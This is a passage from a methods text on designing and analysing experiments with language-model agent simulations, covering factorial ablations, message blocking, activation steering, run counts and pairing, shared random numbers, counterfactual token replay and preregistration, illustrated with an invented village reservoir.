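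The wedding might make Marta fonder of her neighbours, so it is safer to write several placebos and report how much the outcome varies among them. If the placebos' outcomes differ from one another as much as they differ from the original's, the researcher can't attribute the effect to the drought.

### When either of two parts is enough

Matching the text doesn't solve a problem that arises when two parts of the simulation have the same effect. Suppose the invented villagers have two reasons to keep to their quotas, either of which is enough on its own. Each persona says the villager wants the neighbours' good opinion, and each villager remembers a meeting where everyone promised to keep to the quota. The table gives the share of withdrawals within quota. The researcher replaces anything removed with a placebo of the same length.

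| | Promise in memory | No promise |
|---|---|---|
| Line about good opinion | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| No such line | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Starting from the full version, removing either the promise or the line alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the share by 0.30. A researcher who ran only the two single ablations would wrongly conclude that both parts were irrelevant. More runs would make that conclusion look firmer, because the true effect of each single removal is exactly zero.

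Adding a part back to a bare version shows effects that the single ablations miss. Here the share is 0.45 in the bare version, which has neither reason, and adding either one raises the share to 0.75. Addition tests whether a part is sufficient when little else is present, whereas a single ablation tests whether it is necessary when everything else is.

Addition alone can mislead in the opposite case, where the parts work only together. Suppose the promise affects only villagers who care about their neighbours' opinion, so that the share is 0.75 with both parts and 0.45 otherwise. Adding either part to the bare version does not change the share. Removing either part from the full version lowers the share by 0.30, and a researcher who added the two losses would get 0.60, twice the parts' combined effect.

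A factorial ablation runs every combination and measures the dependence directly. It is the interaction from the crossed design of personas and stories, applied to parts that are present or absent. With Y₁₁ for both parts, Y₀₀ for neither, and Y₁₀ and Y₀₁ for one part alone,

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

This is 0.75 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.45 = −0.30 when either part is enough, and 0.75 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.45 = +0.30 when both are needed.

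The number of combinations doubles with each part, so testing all combinations of five parts takes 32 configurations, or 800 runs at 25 runs each. A smaller plan is to run the full version, the bare version, the full version with one part removed, and the bare version with one part added, repeating the last two for every part. For five parts, that takes 12 configurations, or 300 runs. This plan detects both of the cases above, but it can miss a pair of interchangeable parts that work only when a third is present.

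Published ablations often don't use a full factorial design. *AgenticSTS* (2026) compares five configurations of an agent with different kinds of stored knowledge, and states that they are not a full factorial and that neighbouring configurations don't always differ in only one mechanism. *PersonaForge* (2026) tested six versions of a prompt for simulated users. It describes personality traits, human flaws and behaviour settings as a "redundant ensemble", and memory as the part that nothing else could replace.

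A claim that two parts of a simulation reinforce each other requires evidence that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026), a task description increased rebuttals and consistency of stance, and a knowledge base increased the use of evidence. The paper calls the two complementary because together they improved all three measures, but this would also happen if their separate effects simply added up.

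### Removing political identity in layers

In simulations of social media, users often sort themselves into partisan camps. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), Michailidis and Santos, at the University of Amsterdam, used ablation to examine whether this sorting came from the personas. Their platform resembled Twitter and had 500 agents, all run with GPT-4o-mini. Each persona came from a real person's answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey.

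At each step, an agent saw ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five from an algorithm that favoured the opposing party. It could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, it read the author's biography and decided whether to follow that person. The researchers removed three layers of political identity, one after another:

1. The lists of people and institutions that the agent "loves" or "hates", such as Joe Biden or the NRA.
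2. The statement of party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat."
3. The statement of how the agent voted in 2020.

The agents kept milder descriptions, such as "slightly liberal", and their views on the country's main problems. The researchers first removed the layers only from the public biographies, then from the agents' internal personas as well. They ran each version ten times for 5,000 steps.

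They measured sorting with the E-I index, which subtracts the number of ties within parties from the number between parties and divides by the total. If 10 of 100 ties cross party lines, the index is (10 − 90) / 100 = −0.8. Removing layers from the biographies alone produced only small, non-significant changes. When the researchers also changed the internal personas, cross-party ties increased significantly after they had removed the love-and-hate lists and the party statement. Removing the vote strengthened the trend. Strong partisans also lost some of their advantage in reposts.

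The ablation doesn't establish Michailidis and Santos's conclusion that the model treats statements in a persona as instructions to follow. Removing an agent's party should reduce sorting by party even if the model had been using that information sensibly. A better test would keep the information but word it less forcefully, for example by replacing "You love Democrats" with the survey score behind it, a rating above 90 out of 100.

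The order of removal also limits what can be concluded about each layer. Someone who loves Democrats, calls herself a strong Democrat and voted for Biden has described nearly the same thing three times, so the layers may be interchangeable. The study ran only four of the eight possible combinations, and removing the vote first might have changed nothing. It also didn't test full biographies with reduced internal personas, so it can't show whether reducing the internal personas was enough by itself. Because nothing replaced the deleted lines, jobs and hobbies had more weight in the shorter personas. Replacing those lines with lists of loved and hated foods would have been a good placebo.

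The researchers call their results preliminary and expect the lesson about persona design to apply to models after GPT-4o-mini, but this is untested. They cite evidence that 20% to 33% of partisan following on real Twitter crosses party lines, whereas their full personas produced almost no such ties. This striking gap prompted the study. Deleting true facts about the respondents is an odd way to close it, but doing so does identify a likely source of the gap.

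### Blocking and replacing messages

To test a proposed mechanism, the researcher has to interfere with the step thought to produce the effect. In a multi-agent simulation, that step is often a message. Switching off all communication is an imprecise test because different channels can have opposite effects. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), average cooperation in groups was 59% without messages, 92% with public messages, and 70% with private messages alone. For Gemini, private messages alone reduced cooperation from 55.5% to 31.5%, perhaps because they allowed side deals.

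Adding a communication channel is also informative, but the gain depends on how much the agents already cooperate. In the pilot for *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), one-word messages raised cooperation among four different models from 0% to 96.7% in a game that rewards coordination. In groups made of two pairs from the same model families, cooperation started at 52.2%, so the rise to 100% was smaller.

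Replacing a message separates the effect of its content from the effect of receiving anything at all. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this with models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text while solving benchmark problems. They compared the real message with no message and with a message of similar length that the sender had produced for a different problem. The total effect then splits exactly in two:

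real − none = (other problem's − none) + (real − other problem's)

On school mathematics problems, messages appeared to make almost no difference to the small model Qwen3-4B, lowering its accuracy by 1.00 percentage point. But a message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and restoring the right content then raised it by 5.17 points. An ablation that only deleted the message would have missed these two sizeable effects. With the larger Qwen3-8B, both estimates changed sign. The tests covered only problem-solving, with 100 and 60 problems, but the effect of any message in a simulation can be split in the same way.

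In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) varied the messages between players in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some pairs exchanged ordinary English and others exchanged nothing. Some had to communicate with ten numbers that had no assigned meaning, while others had to write ten random numbers with no purpose. In a placebo condition, the program inserted random numbers, which looked the same but carried nothing from the other player. In single-round games, agents' choices depended on numbers that agents had written, but not on the inserted ones. The messages raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others, so evidence that agents respond to a message does not establish how it affects the outcome.

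Suppose the researcher thinks the public notice in the invented village works because villagers complain to anyone who draws too much. The program could replace every message about somebody's withdrawal with one of similar length about something else. If the notice's effect shrinks, complaints probably caused part of it, and the remaining effect is closer to the notice's direct effect than to its total effect.

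Several details can spoil this test. The filter has to run in both villages, or it becomes part of the treatment. Tomas will remember complaining to Marta, who never received the complaint, so he may grow angrier when she carries on as before. The filter would also replace praise for frugal villagers. A placebo filter that replaces the same number of messages on other subjects would show how much of the change comes from garbled conversation.

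### CAMO's search for causes

These tests start from a mechanism that the researcher already has in mind. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAMO*, automate the search for one. Their system, released in April 2026, uses language models outside the simulation to look for causes of a collective outcome, such as polarisation. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model reads background texts and proposes variables, along with rival hypotheses about how they affect the outcome.
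2. The system turns these into quantities that it can calculate from the simulation's records, such as ratios or measures of a network.
3. It keeps a quantity if it improves predictions of the outcome and drops those that the others make redundant. The aim is the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that leaves the rest with nothing to add.
4. Statistical tests on the records suggest causal links. Some have no clear direction, because a correlation looks the same either way.
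5. For the unclear links, the system reruns the simulation with one variable set to different values and everything else held as fixed as possible. It confirms a link if the effect is consistent, and revises the hypothesis if the results contradict it.

Yu and colleagues tested CAMO on a simulated food-delivery service with a known causal structure. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it found both variables in the Markov boundary and recovered the causal graph with one error, an extra link. The best rival method made three errors with the same language model, and a standard statistical method made 23. CAMO made between one and nine errors depending on the language model, so its advantage depends partly on which model it uses.

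In two other simulators the true causes were unknown, so the researchers tested whether CAMO's graph could identify interventions that work. For each outcome they chose 12 interventions in advance, many of them placebos or very weak changes, and ran each with several random seeds. An intervention counted as successful if it changed the outcome significantly. CAMO ranked the interventions by how strongly its graph connected each one to the outcome. The table gives the share of the top five that were successful.

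| Outcome | CAMO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination in Smallville, a simulated town | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Polarisation in AgentSociety, a simulated society | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spread of inflammatory messages in AgentSociety | 0.60 | 0.26 |

On average over three runs, about three of CAMO's five suggestions worked. The score doesn't measure the size or direction of an effect. At the usual 5% significance threshold, ten interventions that did nothing would yield at least one false success about 40% of the time. The ranking depends only on which mechanism an intervention changes. Smallville has 12 interventions but only five such mechanisms, so some interventions share a mechanism and get equal scores, even if one changes it strongly and another barely changes it.

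Yu and colleagues also removed parts of CAMO itself, this time with GPT-5 mini. Without the counterfactual reruns in step 5, the system identified the outcome's immediate causes as well as before, with a score of 0.80 out of 1, but the number of irrelevant variables rose from one to three and the number of errors in the graph from five to ten. The reruns therefore mainly remove false causes. When the hypotheses drawn from background texts were removed instead, the score fell to 0 and the number of errors rose to 23. A system that relies this heavily on what a language model expects may overlook a cause that nobody has written about. These tests also removed only one part at a time, so they can't show whether CAMO's parts substitute for one another.

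### Steering the model without words

Steering, or pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, bypasses the text altogether. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, dated September 2026, compares two forms of it with persona prompts in Llama-3.3-70B. One form uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activity into thousands of features that people can label, and turns up a feature such as risk-taking. The other trains a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction separating one kind of choice from another. It then adds that direction to the activity h at one layer:

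h′ = h + λŵ

where ŵ is the direction, scaled to length one, and λ sets the strength.

In one task, 40 agents chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of n tokens or nothing. Without intervention, they switched to the gamble when n reached about 125. A persona called "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" lowered the switching point to between 20 and 25. Turning up features lowered it to around 65 to 75. With the probe, the researchers could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200, missing the target by about two tokens on average.

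Steering's advantage over prompting was clearest for risk, but steering didn't always do better. In a bargaining game, worked examples in the prompt moved agents' decisions gradually. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised creativity scores for uses of a brick by 1.52 points, while feature steering lowered them by 0.23.

Steering leaves the wording of the persona and the story unchanged, which removes one source of entanglement, but traits can still be entangled inside the model. The researchers trained the risk probe on the unsteered model's own choices while they varied the prize, and labelled each gamble as high risk-taking. But that model mostly gambled when the prize was large. The probe may therefore have learned a direction for "the prize is large" as well as one for "this person likes risk", and steering along either would make an agent gamble sooner. In the bargaining game, they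 labelled accepted offers as altruistic, although a purely selfish player would also accept a low offer rather than get nothing.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the problem across 67 behaviours in three small open models. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so general disturbance to the model doesn't explain the side effects. The effect on a pair often depended on which behaviour was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The study tested the behaviours of an AI assistant, not of simulated people, but nothing suggests that steering greed or trust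 would have fewer side effects.

Reply length is a confound here too. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) removed a direction linked to empathy from a Gemma model and found that replies became about 34 words shorter. Under one of two scoring methods, most of the drop in empathy disappeared after the analysis controlled for reply length and prompt.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a small Qwen model towards altruism and raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. They also found separate directions for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from others, but the two overlapped. In the village, steering Marta towards altruism could therefore also make her expect more generosity from Tomas, which would change two things at once. Steering towards forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but act less forgiving in several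 games. Researchers who steer agents should therefore measure what the agents do as well as what they say.

Steering thus moves part of the entanglement inside the model, where nobody can see it by reading the prompt. It can still serve as a second version of a treatment, alongside a persona line about greed. The researcher can steer with a random direction of the same strength as a placebo, and can ask the steered model the fill-in questions to find out what else has changed.

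The program also has to steer only the calls that write Marta's choices. The same model may also summarise her memories and act as game master. Steering every call would make her greedy, but it would also bias her memory summaries and perhaps change how much water the game master says she took.

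## Repeating and pairing runs

Every treatment, ablation and placebo edit produces a difference between two sets of runs, and part of that difference is due to chance. To judge how much, a researcher has to know what counts as one observation and how many the study needs. Pairing the runs can reduce the chance variation, but it also raises the harder question of what a particular run would have produced under the other condition.

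### One run, one observation

In the invented village, each condition has 30 runs with 40 withdrawals per run, or 1,200 withdrawals. Villagers influence one another only within a run, so each condition provides 30 independent observations, not 1,200.

Suppose 65% of withdrawals are within quota. If the 40 withdrawals in a run were independent, the share within quota would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or 0.075. If the actual standard deviation is 0.20, the variance is seven times as large, and the 40 withdrawals carry about as much information as six independent ones.

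Counting each withdrawal as an observation gives a standard error of 0.019 for the difference between the two conditions, while counting each run as one gives 0.052. With the smaller figure, a notice that had no effect would look significant at the 5% level about 46% of the time.

Statisticians call the factor of seven the design effect. With n observations in each run, it is

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

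where the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike two observations from the same run are. An ICC of only 0.155 is enough to produce a design effect of seven when n is 40.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) estimated the ICC for eight copies of one Qwen model that discussed how to divide a budget. The copies answered a ten-question personality test before and after 30 rounds of conversation. The ICC ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, and the design effect reached 1.91, so eight agents could provide only about as much information as four independent ones. When the ICC is negative, agents in the same run differ more than chance would suggest, so using the number of agents as the sample size understates certainty. This might happen among villagers if one person's heavy draw left less for the rest.

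The study's main result is weaker evidence of dependence than its title suggests. In one scenario, the copies' answers shifted by 1.68 points in total after conversation and by 0.76 without it. But eight agents could all shift independently of one another. Copies that wrote alone for the same number of model calls shifted by 1.45 points, which was not significantly different from the shift among copies that talked. The simpler reason to count runs is that the agents read one another's words.

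*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, such as a single reply, from the unit of analysis, which is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. Analysing replies as if they were independent participants is called pseudoreplication.

### Choosing the number of runs

Without pairing, the difference between two averages of R runs has a standard error of √(2σ²/R), where σ is the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ at the 5% level, a study needs roughly

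R = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

runs in each condition. With σ = 0.20, an effect of 0.15 takes 28 runs per condition. An effect of 0.05, the minimum in the strong version of the reservoir claim, takes 251.

The researcher has to estimate σ from a pilot, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.14 to 0.37. Since R depends on the square of σ, the study might need anywhere from half to more than three times as many runs as planned. It is safer to plan for a σ above the pilot's estimate.

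Under some tests, a very small study can't produce a significant result. An exact permutation test calculates how often a random relabelling of the runs would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. Zheng, Luo and Luu had three runs per condition in some tests and therefore treated one of these, an ablation of the agents' memory, as exploratory.

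Published studies vary widely in how many runs they use. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates agents that compete or cooperate for energy, used five seeds per setting and warns against reading much into small differences. With σ = 0.20, five runs per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.35 or more. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran its simulated technology forum 30 times and compared the results with 30 separate months of a real forum. Thirty runs is a common choice, but it would be far too few to detect an effect of 0.05 in the village.

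### How pairing reduces the noise

A pair consists of one run with the notice and one without it that share some of their luck. If both villages happen to get greedy villagers, compliance falls in both, and the difference between them may hardly change. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes of the public and private runs in a pair. If each has variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

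Averaging over R independent pairs divides this by R:

Var(average effect) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/R

With σ = 0.20 and 30 pairs, the standard error is √(0.08/30), or 0.052, if the paired runs are uncorrelated, and √(0.032/30), or 0.033, if their correlation is 0.6. Uncorrelated runs would need 75 per condition to reach 0.033. The next table shows the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

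| True effect | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 63 | 44 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 251 | 176 | 101 |

Pairing doesn't change the average effect, because each run on its own still has the same probability of each outcome. But the analysis has to use the pairs, so the researcher subtracts the private result from the public one in each pair and divides the standard deviation of the 30 differences by √30 to get the standard error. The differences already reflect the correlation between paired results, so the researcher doesn't have to guess ρ. If ρ is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

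Paired runs can most easily share the random draws that the program makes before a run begins. If the study uses a new cast for each run, the program can instead draw one cast of four villagers per pair and use it in both villages. Suppose that differences between casts account for 0.024 of the total variance of 0.040, and that the notice has the same effect on every cast. Sharing the cast then gives a correlation of 0.024/0.040 = 0.6 between the paired outcomes. Sharing a cast works with any model. In a study with one fixed cast, though, most of the remaining randomness comes from how the model samples words.

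### Why the same seed is not enough

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Using one seed for both runs of a pair often fails to give corresponding events the same random numbers, even in classical agent-based models. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why with a small epidemic example.

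In their example, the program uses its first random number to determine whether person 1 catches a disease. If so, it uses the second to set the incubation time and the third to determine whether person 2 is infected. Now the researcher vaccinates person 1, who stays healthy. The program no longer needs an incubation time, so it uses the second number to determine whether person 2 is infected. Person 2 may therefore fall ill in one run and not in the other, although person 2's risk has not changed.

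The average over many runs is still correct, but the paired runs no longer match. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) notes that the correlation between runs that share a seed tends to be small in practice.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that extra events can't change the numbers later ones receive. In the village, the label might be "withdrawal, Marta, round six". Someone has to decide which events count as the same in both runs and therefore get the same random numbers. If Marta meets Tomas at the pump in one run and Ines in the other, the label could refer to Marta's meeting in round six, or to the meeting of two particular people.

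### How paired texts drift apart

Two language-model runs soon diverge even when their random numbers match perfectly. A model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, based on all the text before it, so once one token differs, the probabilities of every later token change. The notice also ensures that the prompts differ from the second round on. Tomas complains in one village and stays quiet in the other, Marta answers his complaint, and soon the two runs are using the same random numbers to choose words in unrelated conversations. The correlation between the runs may be high in round one and close to zero by round ten, so the shared seed helps little when comparing outcomes for the whole run. Ye and colleagues' paired social networks could have drifted apart in the same way.

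*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how early runs diverge when an agent repeats the same programming task. Temperature controls how freely a model picks less likely tokens. With one model at a temperature of 1.0, half of the comparisons between runs had diverged by the fifth token. At a temperature of zero, where the model should always take the most likely token, half had still diverged by the 56th. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that a small disturbance to a model's internal activity can leave the text unchanged for a while and then suddenly make it diverge.

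Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to make runs match. It changes the configuration, so the study estimates the effect for agents that always choose the most likely token. It also doesn't remove all variation in the starting conditions. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), runs at temperature zero still differed because each began with newly assigned agent names, which entered the conversation.

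The remaining differences at temperature zero come largely from rounding. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A company that hosts a model may process a request alongside others, which can alter that order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) fixed the seed, set the temperature to zero, and got identical content in 83.99% of cases. If each of the 40 withdrawals in a village run had that chance of matching, independently of the others, all 40 would match about once in a thousand runs.

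Some hosted models offer no seed setting, and others don't guarantee that the same seed gives the same answer. A provider may also replace the model during a study. In one of Zheng, Luo and Luu's comparisons, the DeepSeek runs with and without conversation used different model identifiers, so the difference in results might come from the model. Alternating between conditions, instead of finishing one before starting the other, would spread a model change over both.

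A researcher can check a pairing scheme by running a few pairs with no treatment in either village. If the two runs in a pair differ as much as unrelated runs do, sharing a seed isn't helping, and independent runs are just as good and easier to explain. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) generated games with and without communication independently, but paired 60 runs by seed when it altered the internal activity of models under the researchers' control.

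### Branching from a saved state

A more reliable way to give two runs the same chance events is to branch both from a shared beginning. The program simulates five private rounds, saves the complete state, and continues one copy with the notice and another without it. Chance events in the first five rounds can't create a difference between the copies, because both copies include them.

"Everything" covers more than the transcript. *WhatIf* (2026), a tool for exploring simulated emergencies and policies, saves agents' positions, decisions, messages and prompt histories, and the program's background counters, after every round. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) adds the state of the random number generators. In the village, a researcher might forget the queue of undelivered messages.

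According to *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework with this kind of branching, any difference after the fork is due to what the researcher scheduled for each branch. This is true only if the rest of the simulation is deterministic or both branches share their later noise. Otherwise, two branches without the notice would also drift apart, so the researcher can't determine the notice's effect from a single pair and needs several continuations with the notice and several without it.

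Branching also changes the estimand to the effect of introducing a notice in round six, after five rounds of privacy. Villagers with established grudges may react differently from villagers who had a notice from the start. Branches that share the same first five rounds also aren't independent. A hundred branches from one saved state give a precise estimate for that state, but generalizing to other villages requires many separate runs of the first five rounds.

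The timing of the fork also determines which effect the comparison estimates. Suppose Marta drew 180 litres in round four, and the researcher deletes this from everyone's memory in round six. The water is still missing from the reservoir, so the comparison estimates a controlled direct effect of the memory, with the loss of water held fixed. The villagers may also puzzle over the low level. To estimate the total effect of Marta's withdrawal, the researcher has to fork the run before she makes it.

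### Replaying the noise of one run

Suppose the reservoir runs dry in the seventeenth private run. Whether it would have lasted if that village had had a notice is a run-level counterfactual question. An average over other runs doesn't answer it, and the reservoir in a new public run might last only because the random draws were more favorable. One approach is to record the random noise used to sample every token in the original run and reuse it in a rerun with the notice.

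Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max method. The method takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each possible token, adds a separate random number to each logarithm, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gave it. A program can generate such a number by computing −ln(−ln u), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

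Take an invented vocabulary of three words for how much Marta draws compared with the previous round.

| Word | Recorded noise | Private probability | Private total | Public probability | Public total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| less | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| same | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| more | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −1.21 |

1. In the private run, "more" has the highest total, so Marta draws more. The program records the three noise values.
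2. The researcher adds the notice to the prompt, and the model gives the three words new probabilities.
3. The program adds the recorded noise to the new logarithms. Now "less" has the highest total, so with the same luck Marta would have drawn less.
4. The program appends "less" to the text and repeats the procedure for the next word, with the noise recorded at that position.

In practice it is enough to save the state of the random number generator at each token and regenerate the noise.

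The method has a property called counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the original probability of the word that won and p′ᵢ its new one. Another word j can replace it only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

In the table, the probability of "less" grew by a factor of 2.5 and the probability of "more" fell to 0.4 times its old value, so a switch was possible. If the notice had instead raised "more" to 0.60, left "same" at 0.30 and lowered "less" to 0.10, Marta would certainly still have drawn "more", whereas a fresh draw would give "more" only 60% of the time.

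Stability is an assumption about the sampling noise, and no experiment on the model's outputs can confirm it. Another standard sampler lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the word at a random point. With the point at 0.6, the private probabilities again give "more", but the public ones give "same". Each word has the same probability under both samplers, yet they give different answers about what Marta would have done. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, make the general point that a counterfactual isn't defined until someone specifies how the sampling works. They defend the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice. They also show how to infer plausible noise from a finished text when nobody recorded the original noise.

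Replaying the noise doesn't prevent long texts from diverging after an edit. Chatzi and colleagues had a small Llama model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magic island and loses everything. When they changed her name to Maeve and replayed the noise, the story began with the same words, but Maeve was reunited with her lost love. Across 4,000 edited answers, text generated with replayed noise still stayed closer to the original than text generated with new noise.

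The method needs the model's token probabilities and control over the sampler. Researchers have both when they run an open model, but many hosted services return only a few probabilities or none. The same technique can strengthen ordinary pairing. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave different models the same noise to compare their test scores. They needed 40% fewer samples for one pair of models and up to 75% fewer for very similar ones, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.4 and 0.75. With very different models, the correlation was near zero. A ten-round village simulation would probably gain much less, because its texts can diverge over the run, whereas the test answers were single multiple-choice letters.

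### Two objections to replayed noise

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that the noise is tied to tokens, not to their meanings. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Replaying the noise from the first scene favours "2" again, which makes a cautious agent act recklessly.

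Their alternative works with a label for the meaning of an action, such as "cautious" or "courageous":

1. Label what the agent actually did, and infer what this implies about the chance factors behind the label.
2. Work out which label those factors would produce in the new situation.
3. Choose an action that fits the label, according to how likely the model is to take each action there.

The method needs only samples from the model, so it works with hosted models. It gives the same probabilities as running the model normally when averaged over the chance factors. However, someone has to choose the labels. If Marta's heavy draw is labelled "greedy", her counterfactual self will tend to be greedy, but if it is labelled "worried about drought", she may respond to the notice differently. Pona and colleagues report that their counterfactuals preserve meaning better than replayed tokens do, which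 the method is designed to achieve.

The objection matters less if Marta chooses from the same list in both villages, because "2" then means the same thing in each. It matters most for free conversation, where the fourteenth word of a complaint does not correspond to the fourteenth word of a greeting.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects the idea that there is any hidden luck to carry over. A language model is meant to be random, and on this view the noise is a detail of the software. If prompt x produced output y, the probability that a different prompt x* would have produced y* is simply

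P(y* | x*)

The formula does not depend on the original output, so the researcher finds out what the model might have written by running it again with the new prompt. Beckers treats stability, a preference for counterfactuals that resemble the original output, as optional. Stability helps when comparing models using few samples, but it hinders the search for a small prompt change that leads to a very different answer.

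Which account is better depends on whether the noise represents anything. In a model of an epidemic, a random number may represent real differences that the model leaves out, such as how closely two people stood. It is harder to say what the noise behind Marta's fourteenth word represents, and the researcher could swap the sampler without changing any probability. Beckers's account is therefore the better default for simulated villagers. On either view, shared noise remains useful for estimating averages, because those estimates don't depend on any claim about what would have happened.

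In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) tested replay with an agent that configured a simulated mobile network. They predicted what would have happened if the agent's user had asked for something else. When they replayed the agent's noise and inferred the network's, the average error for data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run. But they defined the true answer as a rerun with the same random seed. That definition should favor a method that keeps the original run's randomness, so the result doesn't settle whether a same-seed rerun is the right standard.

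### Which claims need a run-level answer

Most claims about a treatment require only averages. For example, a district deciding whether to post withdrawals can't control chance events, so it wants to know how villages do on average with and without a notice. Averages are also enough for claims about groups, such as the claim that the effect is larger among ambitious villagers.

Many questions about a particular run don't require replayed noise. To ask whether a notice in round six would have saved the seventeenth village, the researcher can return to the village's state after round five and generate 100 continuations with the notice and 100 without. If the reservoir survives in 70 of the first set and 40 of the second, the notice would have raised the reservoir's chance of survival by about 30 percentage points. This fits Beckers's account, in which events before the change keep their actual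 outcomes and everything the change affects is drawn again.

Replay is necessary only for claims about what would have happened with the same random draws, such as "this village would have survived". Papers that make these claims should name the sampler, since another one could give a different answer.

Claims about how many runs a treatment helped or harmed also depend on an assumption about how luck in one run matches luck in the other. Suppose the reservoir survives in 60% of private runs and 80% of public ones. If the runs are paired at random, the notice appears to save the reservoir in 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% of pairs and to ruin it in 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%. If luck is matched so that a village that survives without the notice always survives with it, the notice saves the reservoir in 20% of pairs and ruins it in none. The average effect is 20 points in both cases. The two survival rates alone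 imply only that the notice ruins between 0% and 20% of villages, and more runs of either kind won't narrow that range.

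## Registering the design and reporting the result

By this stage the researcher has chosen wordings, models, placebo edits, a pairing scheme and a number of runs, and can change any of them after a disappointing result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that experiments with people also leave room for choice, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions anyone can try. Standard machine-learning tests are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave less to choose. Experiments with AI agents are both cheap and flexible, and published papers often omit the versions a researcher discarded.

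Vaccaro illustrates the danger with anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number seen beforehand. She tested language models under 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question, anchor distance, anchor presentation and outlier rule. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed anchoring and truthfully report a consistent finding.

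Suppose that in the invented village the public notice has no effect when averaged over wordings, but its effect under individual wordings varies with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 30 runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs, a randomly chosen wording gives a significant rise in compliance about 26% of the time. A researcher who tries five wordings will find at least one such rise about 78% of the time. Most of these rises are real effects of the notice under that particular wording, so another team that reruns the same files will usually get the same result and won't learn from it that the researcher tried other wordings.

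*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this search to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust variables, data or tests until a result becomes significant, and notes that people may do it without realising.

### Two studies of analytic flexibility

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices change the results of simulated surveys. Using real people's survey data, he had language models answer as those people under many configurations and compared the two sets of answers.

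| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 85 people who completed two psychological scales | 500 respondents to a 2016 US election survey |
| Models | Nine | Four |
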